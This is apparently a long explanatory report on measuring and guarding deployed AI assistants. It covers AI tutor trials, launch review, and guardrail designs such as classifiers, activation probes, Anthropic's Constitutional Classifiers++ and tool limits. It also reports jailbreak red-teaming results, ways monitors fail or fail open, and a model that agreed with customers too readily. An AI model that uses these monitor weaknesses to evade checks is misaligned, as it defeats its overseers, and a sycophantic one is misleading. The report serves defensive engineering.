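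This is a fair argument for engagement as a measure of demand, since an entertainment product that nobody returns to has clearly failed, but engagement doesn't measure welfare. If a user chats for an extra hour, the metrics rise by the same amount whether the character is funny or the user is lonely and can't stop. Meta lists well-being among the purposes of its characters, but its report contains no measure of users' well-being, loneliness or regret. It shows that the share of the model's replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, but that doesn't measure how users felt.

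These tests could not have shown whether Meta's characters harm people, and a week is probably too short for any harm to appear. A few months after a test, Meta could ask a random sample of users in both arms whether they were glad of the time they had spent and how often they saw friends.

Engagement is an even worse goal for the retailer, because a customer with a broken headset wants a short conversation and no need to come back.

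### Three trials of AI tutors

Education is one of the few fields where researchers have measured outcomes at scale, because schools already hold exams. Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all published in 2026, had very different results. The trials report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. An improvement of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

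| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms | Remedial maths students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors |
| Tutor | Google's Gemini, in lessons that teachers planned and led | Khanmigo, one click away from practice exercises | An AI tutor built into the course |
| Outcome | Maths test from an outside company | District maths test | Final grades |
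| Effect | +0.26 SD after eight weeks | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI, describes the trial in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the maths classrooms to use Gemini for two of their four weekly lessons. In these lessons, teachers introduced the topic, had students work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a discussion. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so the training alone can't explain the difference.

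Google estimates that the gain equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be a tenth of the estimate. The AEA RCT Registry entry lists only 1,423 students with results from both tests (the balanced panel), about four in five of those who enrolled. The estimate could be biased if the two groups lost different kinds of student. Stronger students also gained more, so the tutor may have widened their lead over weaker ones.

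In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned one or two of the three grades in each school to practise on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, over two school years. The other grades continued with their usual remedial lessons, which often included other maths software. The gain with Khanmigo was about the same as earlier research had found for Khan Academy without AI.

Records of students' messages suggest why. In the second year, 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The benefit probably came from the practice rather than from Khanmigo, although the study design can't separate their effects because the same students received both.

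Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, emphasises 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation in the second year. That is a reasonable effect to measure, but a school district deciding whether to buy the program should expect an effect closer to 0.06 or 0.08 SD, because students leave the remedial program as they improve.

The university trial, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues), compared sections of the same course with and without the tutor. Access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation on the course website by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, the loss in grades was 0.29 SD and less certain (P < 0.10). The tutor may have drawn students away from activities that were teaching them more. However, grades measure learning less directly than an outside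 test does. If participation counts towards the grade, students who participate less will get lower grades even if they learn as much. With only 30 instructors, differences in how strictly they grade could also have affected the result.

The most likely reasons for the different results are who directed the use of the tutor and what it replaced. In Sierra Leone, which has a shortage of qualified teachers, teachers built lessons around Gemini, and 69% of students reached the 12 hours of use that the researchers had requested. In Tennessee, students had to ask for help and mostly didn't. At the university, students seem to have used the tutor in place of existing coursework. But the trials also differ in student age, model, subject and test, so no one can attribute the gap to a single cause.

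A fourth trial supports the view that how people use a tutor matters a great deal. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped university instructors design AI tools for their own classes. They randomly assigned classes to start immediately or a term later, and compared the results with those of earlier years. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59).

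The trial also tracked engagement, through records such as attendance and homework completion, and satisfaction, through course evaluations. Neither changed detectably, so a team that watched only those two would have concluded that the tools did nothing. In a voluntary survey, students who said the AI tools improved their experience outnumbered those who said the tools worsened it by about 16 to 1, but only 41% of those invited replied.

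### Who can stop a launch

The retailer's main metric should measure the outcome as directly as is practical. For a change to the refund prompt, that could be the share of all customers whose problem is solved within seven days. Guardrail metrics would include wrongful refunds, repeat contacts and waiting time. Messages per conversation and containment can help to explain a result, but the retailer shouldn't judge the change by them.

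Metrics cover only the problems someone thought to measure, and an A/B test of ordinary size can't detect rare harms. People who know the product well should therefore read replies from the old and new versions, without knowing which is which, and write down their concerns before they see the A/B results. If they see good results first, they may dismiss a vague worry.

A vague worry is hard to weigh against a precise number, so the next step is to turn it into a test. If a reviewer feels that the new version agrees with customers too readily, a colleague could collect 200 messages in which the customer is plainly wrong and count how often each version agrees. Suppose the old version does so 20 times and the new one 44 times. If the two versions were equally likely to agree, a gap that large would appear in only about one in a thousand such tests. OpenAI's testers had noticed something of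 this kind, and a test like this might have helped them identify it before the launch.

Experts can also be wrong, for example when they dislike an unfamiliar style that customers find clearer. A team that gives every reviewer a permanent veto will release very little. It seems better to let any reviewer delay a launch for a fixed time, perhaps five working days, while the team investigates the objection. If a test finds no problem, or if no one can think of a test, a named person decides whether to launch and records the reasons. A reviewer's approval should not override a failed guardrail metric.

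As with sensitive experiments, this person should come from outside the product team and have no bonus or target that depends on the launch. OpenAI promised that behaviour problems would block launches, but did not say in its post who would decide this. Most updates, such as a slightly better prompt, can wait a week with little harm, but a faulty version may send thousands of customers promises that the company then has to honour or break.

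Some effects appear only months after the launch decision. To measure them, the retailer can keep a holdout group of randomly chosen customers who always go straight to staff instead of the assistant. With 5,000 customers a week and 5% of them in the holdout group, the retailer would need about 11 weeks for an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference in the share of problems solved. It could then follow both groups for a year to see which customers buy again.

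## How do guardrails work?

A guardrail acts on a single request while the application is still handling it. By contrast, when a deployer withdraws a faulty version, some customers have already received its replies. The main kinds of guardrail differ in what they examine and how they decide whether there is a problem.

| Kind | What it examines | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or format check | Text, numbers, tool arguments | Code compares them with a pattern, list or limit |
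| Personal-data filter | Text on its way to the model, the customer or the logs | Code matches patterns, and a model tags names and addresses |
| Trained safety classifier | A message or an exchange | A model scores each category, and code applies a threshold |
| Policy model | Text and a written policy | A language model applies the policy and writes a verdict |
| Grounding check | A reply and the evidence behind it | A model tests whether the evidence supports each claim |
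| Activation probe | Numbers inside the main model | A small formula or network turns them into a score |
| Tool limit | A proposed action | Code checks permissions, amounts and approvals |

### Rules and personal data

Fixed rules take almost no compute and give the same result every time. indepth.dev's *Building Model Armor* points out that when a compliance team asks why the software blocked a request, a matched pattern is easier to explain than a classifier's score. But a rule catches only what its author anticipated, so a list that bans "guaranteed refund" will miss "you'll definitely get your money back".

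Format validation checks the model's structured output against rules. The retailer's refund function might accept only an existing order number, a currency code and a positive amount. If the model supplies "about ninety dollars" as the amount, the code rejects the call and returns an error, and the model can try again. The deployer should cap the number of retries, because repeated mistakes can run up a large bill.

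Filters for personal data start with items with a fixed structure, such as payment card numbers. These end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so code can find a run of 16 digits and test it. About one random number in ten passes, so the filter will occasionally flag a parcel number as a card number. Names and addresses have no check digit, so a model has to recognise them from context.

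Masking replaces each item with a label such as CUSTOMER_1. If the software keeps a private table of labels and real values, it can restore the customer's name after the model has written the reply, and the model's provider never receives the name. Too much masking breaks the application, because the assistant can't look up an order if the filter has hidden its number. The retailer can mask more strictly in its logs than in the prompt.

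### Trained classifiers and written policies

A trained safety classifier learns its categories from labelled examples. The categories in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) include drug crimes, dangerous weapons, defamation and personal privacy. The deployer chooses the score at which the software acts. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system in which each request can set its own categories and threshold, so a bank and a creative-writing site can use the same model with different settings.

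A classifier's built-in categories rarely cover a company's own rules, such as a ban on promising refunds that its policy doesn't allow. But some classifiers can take new categories at run time. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for example, uses its own list by default, but *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) replaced that list with the policy of the social network Bluesky.

A policy model takes its policy as part of the prompt, so staff can edit the policy in minutes without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when a subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, when a developer has too few examples to train one, or when good explanations matter more than speed. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a smaller model with one mode that writes out its reasoning before the verdict and another that skips the reasoning.

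The disadvantage is cost, because the model has to process a long policy and then write its answer. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) notes that this is more expensive even when a team caches the policy. A written verdict also provides no score to adjust, so the deployer has no direct way to accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. TechInformed reports that OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks.

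The retailer could start with a policy model, have staff correct a sample of its labels, and later train a cheaper classifier on the corrected labels.

### Grounding checks as a gate

A grounding check that runs before delivery needs at least a complete sentence, because an incomplete claim may be impossible to judge. For example, "You can return it within 60 days" is false under the retailer's current policy, but the sentence may continue "if you bought it before March".

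Even good checkers flag many sound claims, so blocking every flagged reply would frustrate customers. It seems better to send the flagged claims back to the model for one rewrite, check the new version, and pass the conversation to a person if that version also fails. The retailer could also apply this process only to claims that cost money when they are wrong, such as amounts, deadlines and warranties.

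### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a production guardrail meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, from 2025, checked prompts with one classifier and replies with another. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples it generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

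The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, came from three changes.

The first change was an exchange classifier, which examines a reply together with its prompt. The reply "Yes, you can keep charging it" is good advice if the user asked about a headset with a drained battery, but dangerous if they asked about a swollen battery. A classifier that receives only the reply can't distinguish the two cases. The exchange classifier checks the prompt first, then the reply in batches of tokens as the model generates it. It used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers.

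The second change was a cascade. A cheap classifier screened every exchange and sent only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that cost about three times as much. A flag from the cheap classifier led to a second check, not a refusal, so it could be oversensitive without annoying users. An earlier Anthropic post, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives the cost of such a design as

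total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches stage 2. If stage 2 costs 1 unit per exchange, stage 1 costs about a third of a unit, and 10% of traffic goes on, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The weakness of a cascade is that the better classifier never receives an exchange that the cheap one wrongly passes.

The third change replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which the model uses to choose the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input, so it reuses work that the model has already done. For token t, the probability of harm is

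p_t = σ(z_t), where z_t = w · h_t + b and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h_t is the list of activations from all layers, w is a list of weights the probe learns in training, and b is a constant. To compute w · h_t, multiply each activation by its weight and add the results. A z of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a z of 3 gives 95%. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

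A score based on a single token is erratic, so during training the probe averages z over the last 16 tokens:

average z = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose one harmless token has a z of 8 while the 15 before it have a z of −4. Without smoothing, the probability of harm would jump to 99.97%. Averaging z over all 16 tokens gives −3.25, which lowers the probability to about 4%. In live use, the system instead uses a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens, m_t = αz_t + (1 − α)m_(t−1), where α is between 0 and 1, so it stores only one number instead of the last 16.

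Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat those openings as suspicious. Anthropic therefore weights each token's error in proportion to e^(average z/τ), where τ is a constant, so the tokens with the highest scores count most. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any token that would cause a false alarm.

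In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Combining them works better than using either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. The probe uses almost no compute, so the total is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. This matches the reduction Anthropic measured.

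| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious failures in red-teaming | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. In shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries. In the paper, this rate includes any flagged queries that really were harmful, though Anthropic presents it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38% in the 2025 paper as the baseline; the drop is about a third from the 0.073% in the table. The cascade without a probe refused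 slightly less traffic than the final system.

Red-teaming participants spent about 1,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They found one serious failure, defined as a single strategy that worked on more than five of the questions, and it took 30 hours to find. No strategy worked on all eight.

These results are encouraging, but the counts are small. If the final system were no more robust than the original pair, it would still account for at most one of their 14 combined failures about 15% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. With much effort and automated tools, experts outside the bounty programme later found strategies that worked universally against the two-stage cascade.

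Anthropic ran the reported tests itself, although government institutes also red-teamed some versions. The system targets a narrow class of severe harm, which makes it easier to keep the refusal rate low. Even so, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The tests don't show how well a similar system would catch an incorrect promise of a refund, which looks much like a correct one.

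### Probes outside Anthropic

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that examine only the prompt. Its cascade allows prompts with low probe scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. One version had a slightly lower error than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap.

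They also found that a probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of harmful requests in very long prompts, because the request was a tiny part of the text. The probe they selected instead uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it missed 3%.

Reflection AI's probe for cyber misuse keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each token's score depends on what came before. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown when the software releases each token only after the probe has scored it. With 64 users and four graphics processors, the probe reduced output by 4.8% and increased the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss in output to 0.6%. However, five processors then produced slightly less than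 four had without the probe, so output per processor fell by about a fifth.

Two open projects let other companies use probes. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) comes with trained probes for 29 open models. These probes score the user's intent, the safety of the reply and the risk of hallucination, and add less than 0.5% to the time between tokens. Khatri's *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a library of the same name, which has no trained probes but collects activations from a running model, passes them to whatever probe the deployer has trained, and can stop the reply.

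SingProbe is therefore quicker to start using for a company that runs one of the 29 models and is happy with SingProbe's categories. Undercurrent suits a team with its own labelled data, but its speed under real conditions is unknown. Khatri measured it only on a laptop with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and any slowdown was too small to distinguish from noise.

Both projects require access to the model's internals, so a retailer that rents a closed model through an API can't use either. A probe is trained on a particular model and may become less accurate when that model changes. Khatri advises never using a probe as the only safety control.

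### Limits on tools

Any check on text can miss something, so the deployer also needs to limit the damage that a bad decision can do. Under the principle of least privilege, the assistant gets only the access its task requires. The retailer could restrict order lookups to the logged-in customer's own orders, whatever order number the model supplies, and restrict refunds to the card used for the purchase.

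A limit of $100 per refund still allows 1,000 wrongful refunds in one night, costing $100,000. A daily cap of $5,000 across all customers limits the loss to that amount. The code must reserve the money before it pays, or two simultaneous requests may both be approved against the same remaining $100. Each refund should also carry a unique key so the payment service can detect repeated requests. With such a key, the timeout in the headset trace could not have led to a double payment.

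Computing costs need a cap too. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* recommends limiting tokens per session and spending per customer, so that a malicious user or runaway agent can't use up the month's budget.

A person should approve actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. If the assistant proposes 400 refunds a day and 40 of them exceed $50, reviewing those 40 at three minutes each takes two hours. Reviewing all 400 would take 20 hours, and reviewers with that workload may start approving refunds without reading them. Each approval should cover one exact action, including the order, the amount and the card. If the assistant then changes the amount, the code should require a new approval.

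Checking actions one at a time can miss a dangerous sequence. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose a confidential document. DreamGuard keeps a compact summary of the steps so far and scores each proposed action separately for immediate danger and accumulated risk. It blocks the action if the immediate danger is high, holds it if the combined score passes a threshold, and otherwise lets it run. Each check takes 25 milliseconds on average. In the paper's live test, agents with DreamGuard reached a safety rate of only 73%, so it can supplement fixed limits but not replace them.

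### Choosing a response

When a guardrail finds a problem, the application can respond in several ways:

- Block: send a standard refusal instead of the reply.
- Rewrite: mask a card number, or have the model correct a claim and check it again.
- Ask: request a missing fact or a confirmation, such as "Refund $89 to the card ending 4821?"
- Hand over: pass the conversation and the reason for the flag to a person.
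- Log: deliver the reply and record the flag for later review.

The choice should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do, as well as how much a miss would do. For example, a customer's message that her headset exploded may trigger a weapons classifier. If the application blocks the message, the retailer loses an urgent safety report, whereas handing it to a person does little harm.

When a probe scores a reply as the model writes it, the application can also generate several partial answers and drop the riskiest. In a SingProbe test on prompts chosen because they led to both safe and unsafe answers, dropping the riskier half of the partial answers reduced the share of unsafe completions from about 76% to 53%. That is still high, and generating the extra answers multiplies the computation needed.

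### Before, during or after the reply

Suppose the model takes 0.4 seconds to produce its first word, and a check on the customer's message takes 0.3 seconds. If the model starts after the check finishes, the first word arrives after 0.7 seconds. If both start together, the check adds no delay, because it finishes before the first word is ready. However, the retailer then pays for some replies that it discards when the check blocks a message, and the check must still finish before the system issues any refund.

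A half-second check on the finished reply is more noticeable, because the customer waits 2.5 seconds for the whole text instead of seeing the first words after 0.4 seconds. Decagon's *Designing layered guardrails for reliable AI agents* describes a customer service setup that combines checks during and after generation. Detection of malicious users runs alongside generation and can hold back replies and certain actions, while checks for hallucinations and violations of brand guidelines run just before delivery.

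Checking text as it streams shortens the wait, but the application can't take back words that the customer has already read. The application can hold each token until the token's score arrives, as Reflection AI's system does, or release one sentence at a time. Stopping may also take a moment. Khatri warns that with vLLM, a common program for running models, the model will produce at least one more token after a probe triggers a stop.

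Deployers also have to decide how much of the conversation each check should cover. A check on single messages misses problems that build up over several turns. But a guardrail that rereads the whole history at every turn processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 turns of text in a 20-turn conversation, instead of 20. Caching reduces this computation, and a running summary like DreamGuard's avoids the rereading. Long conversations also give any guardrail more chances to raise a false alarm, so a threshold that works for short chats may interrupt too many long ones.

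### Airbnb's layers

Airbnb's AI customer support agent combines several of these methods, according to the abstract of an engineer's QCon San Francisco talk, *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026). Ordinary code first cleans up disguised text in the user's message. Classifiers then check the message and the agent's draft reply for harmful content and attempts to manipulate the agent. The system also takes repeated offences into account.

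If the system blocks a message, it also removes it from the conversation history, so that the message can't influence later replies.

When a new kind of attack appears, Airbnb can respond first with a list of banned patterns, then with new instructions for a language model, and finally with a trained classifier. The first two are quick to release because they need no training. Airbnb also ran its guardrails in shadow mode before launch and found that one configuration would have blocked too many legitimate messages. The abstract gives no detection or false alarm rates, so it is better evidence of how a large company arranges its guardrails than of how well they work.

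### When the guardrail itself fails

A guardrail can crash, time out or lose its connection. When that happens, the application either continues without the check (failing open) or stops (failing closed). A guardrail service that is unavailable 0.5% of the time will be down for about 3.6 hours a month, so the retailer has to choose whether its assistant runs unprotected or stops during those hours.

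A shop can choose separately for each task whether its assistant fails open or closed when a check doesn't run. Refunds should fail closed, because a customer can wait an hour for her money. Questions about opening hours can fail open. For replies about returns, the assistant could fall back on fixed text from the current policy. The trace should record a check that didn't run differently from one that passed, so that staff can run the missed check later.

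Undercurrent lets a deployer give a probe a time limit, such as 250 milliseconds, and decide whether the reply continues or stops when the limit passes. On vLLM, waiting for one slow probe delays every request in the same batch. The probe can instead run in the background, but then it can't stop a reply. In Khatri's test with a deliberately slow probe, running it in the background left generation speed almost unchanged, but the probe skipped about half of the tokens. When the software waited for the probe to score every token, generation speed fell by 53%.

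After five consecutive failures, Undercurrent logs a warning and switches the probe to a mode that, according to Khatri, has no time limit. A deployer who stops replies on a timeout should therefore test what happens after the fifth failure as well as the first.

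## How much do guardrails catch, and what do they cost?

Even a guardrail that never crashes or times out makes mistakes. Because harmful requests are rare in most applications, it can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

Suppose the retailer's assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its guardrail has a recall of 95%.

| False positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
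|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |

The lower rate seems achievable, at least for a narrow class of harm, because Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged about that share of production traffic.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries at a much higher share of real traffic, roughly 8%, and calculates that 44% of flags would then be correct, which is the result for a check with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. On the retailer's traffic, fewer than one in 1,000 of the same check's flags would be correct.

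These rates apply to single messages. A guardrail with a false positive rate of 0.5% that checks ten customer messages and ten replies per conversation would interrupt about 9.5% of harmless conversations (1 − 0.995²⁰) if its mistakes were independent. The mistakes probably cluster in conversations about certain subjects, so they would affect fewer customers, but some of those customers repeatedly.

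### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harm and blocks more harmless requests. The retailer can compare settings by adding up the cost of both mistakes:

total cost = misses × cost of a miss + wrong blocks × cost of a wrong block

Suppose a wrong block costs $5 in staff time and lost goodwill. These invented settings apply to the same million requests.

| Setting | Misses | Wrong blocks | Total if a miss costs $20 | Total if a miss costs $200 | Total if a miss costs $5,000 |
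|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 100 | 0 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Light | 40 | 50 | $1,050 | $8,250 | $200,250 |
| Medium | 15 | 500 | $2,800 | $5,500 | $77,500 |
| Strict | 5 | 5,000 | $25,100 | $26,000 | $50,000 |

Each of the three guardrail settings is the cheapest for one of the three costs of a miss. When a miss costs $200, the strict setting costs more than having no guardrail.

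For a single request, blocking is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above

cost of a wrong block / (cost of a wrong block + cost of a miss)

With costs of $5 and $200, that is about 2.4%. The rule works only if the guardrail's scores are calibrated, meaning about 2% of requests with a score of 2% are harmful. Scores calibrated on a test set that is half harmful will be far too high for ordinary traffic.

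Choosing a threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a wrong block. Moving from medium to strict prevents ten misses and adds 4,500 wrong blocks, so it makes sense only if a miss is at least 450 times as bad as a wrong block. A team can ask whether it believes that ratio even when the harm, such as an injury, has no sensible dollar value.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that a stricter guardrail on an agent's tool calls stopped more attacks but also blocked more harmless runs. The guardrail grades each call by severity. When it blocked only calls at level 4, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of attack runs, and it wrongly blocked a call in 3.6% of harmless runs. Blocking every call at level 2 or above cut successful attacks to 3.2% but raised wrong blocks to 14.6%. If 1% of an agent's real tasks were attacks, the stricter rule would block about 66 more harmless tasks for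 each extra attack it stopped.

### Adding layers

If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 10% × 10%, or 1%. But a request that is hard for one filter is often hard for the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two filters that check the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

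Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both miss rates are 10% and the correlation is 0.5, the filters together miss 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5%, so the second filter catches 45% of what the first misses, instead of the 90% it would catch if the misses were uncorrelated.

Real filters can be about that correlated. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested gates for agents on 560 actions that the gates should have blocked. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A layer of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% by itself, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges. Adding the rules to a judge therefore helped more than adding the second judge, even though the rules missed more on their own, apparently because rules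 and judges fail on different actions. Adding more rules cut the rule layer's own misses by about a fifth but caught nothing that groups of three judges had let through.

The developers had tuned the rules on some of the test actions, which inflates the rules' score. On an external test set, the rules alone missed 52.9%. Still, the result is a good reason to choose a new layer by what it catches that the existing layers miss, and to give much less weight to how it scores on its own.

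Wrong blocks accumulate too. If any of five filters can stop a request and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, together they can block almost 5% (1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% if their mistakes are independent). The total is lower when filters wrongly block the same requests. But estimates based on individual rates can also be too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from individual measurements that a stack of seven safeguards would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. They had set the four safeguards with adjustable thresholds to block just 1% of ordinary instructions. One likely reason the prediction was too low is that some safeguards alter the prompt, so later ones receive different text.

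### Independent comparisons

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) compared 18 guardrail models. Four models answered 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them unsafe, and three other language models voted on whether each prompt, reply and passage of reasoning was safe. The guardrails' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final replies and 66.3% on the reasoning that a model writes before it replies.

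PolyGuard-8B had the best balance on prompts, missing 9.6% of unsafe ones and wrongly flagging 9.1% of safe ones. Most prompts in the test set were unsafe, so most of its flags there were correct. On the retailer's million requests, the same error rates would produce about 90 correct flags and 91,000 wrong ones.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is a broader test that includes commercial products, covering 33 systems from 17 developers. The three researchers, none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, measured how much each system caught, how often it was wrong, how long it took and what it cost. They tested plainly harmful requests, prompt injections (text meant to override an application's instructions) and jailbreaks (requests rewritten to get past a model's refusal).

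| System | Task | Caught | Harmless text flagged | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Harmful requests | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | Harmful requests | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| PIGuard | Prompt injections | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s |
| Lakera Guard | Prompt injections | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s |
| Lakera Guard | Jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s |

Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught the most jailbreaks and injections but also flagged most of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak sets. Whether those flags are mistakes depends partly on how "harmless" is defined. Waibl and colleagues count a harmless request as harmless even when it is written in the form of an attack, but a company that wants to stop every attempt at manipulation might want many of those prompts flagged.

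Qwen3Guard's 0.0% false positive rate is also uncertain, because the test used only 300 harmless prompts and left out borderline ones. Finding no errors in 300 prompts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 wrong blocks per million harmless requests. The researchers repeated the test on the same prompts, which doesn't narrow that range.

Guardrail rankings go out of date quickly. The *BELLS Leaderboard*, from an earlier round of testing by the same French research centre, CeSIA, found that commercial monitoring systems performed poorly and that a general-purpose model did significantly better. In the 2026 test, the best specialised filters matched the best general models on plainly harmful requests, and specialised filters were typically about five times as fast. General models were still the better choice for detecting jailbreaks.

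### Harmless questions about dangerous subjects

Over-blocking is worst when an innocent question contains alarming words, such as when the retailer's customer asks whether her battery could explode. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) tested filters on 238 harmless Chinese questions about law and compliance, such as whether a certain act is a crime under a given article. Two models without special training wrongly flagged 35.7% and 90.3% of them. After training on similar questions, the first model flagged only one question. That training cut its accuracy on a general safety test from 60.3% to 56.8%, until Chen mixed general examples back in.

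A low false positive rate doesn't show that a guardrail works unless its recall is also known, because a filter that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero. On harmless cases based on the California Bar's rules, *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test set unrelated to the PolyGuard model, reports false positive rates of 90% for Llama Guard 2, 11% for Amazon's Bedrock guardrail and zero for Microsoft's Azure Content Safety.

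Guardrails can also give different verdicts when only the language changes. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* describes a test with 30 questions, in English and Farsi, for asylum seekers or the officials who interview them. Three models answered the questions, and three guardrails graded each answer against equivalent English and Farsi versions of a policy. Glider changed its grade by at least two points on a five-point scale for 36% to 53% of the answers, depending on the model. GPT-5-nano reversed its pass or fail verdict on 10% to 21%. FlowJudge's grades almost never changed, but it was more lenient than the human grader, so it may have been consistent only because it passed nearly everything.

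These figures are rough because they come from one human grader and 60 prompts. The study is more useful for showing why context matters. Advising a political refugee to contact the embassy of the country they fled would pass most general safety policies, but it could get the refugee arrested. Guardrails also don't always do better in English; in Wu and colleagues' test, 17 of the 18 scored higher on Chinese prompts.

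The Mozilla.ai guardrails also confirmed legal facts they could not check. At a later workshop, 35 participants compared guardrails with and without tools such as web search (Pakzad, 2026, *From Evaluation to Guardrails*). The two versions gave the same verdict 90% of the time, though in one case search exposed an error that the version without tools had missed.

### Delay

Most guardrails that give a verdict directly are now fast enough to run on every message. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed most of them at 29 to 74 milliseconds per input. Models that wrote out their reasoning first took 425 to 792 milliseconds. The extra time brought little benefit, since the largest of these models scored slightly below a direct classifier that took 64 milliseconds.

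*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber runs on both the user's message and the agent's reply. It produces a single token, "allow" or "block", and reuses the computation for the fixed instructions, which make up about 93% of its input. On one processor, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, excluding network time. At the heaviest load tested, one check in 100 took longer than 104 milliseconds. An agent that runs ten checks in a row at that load has about a 10% chance of at least one taking that long, so the median alone understates the delays agents can face.

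### Why a company's own results may differ

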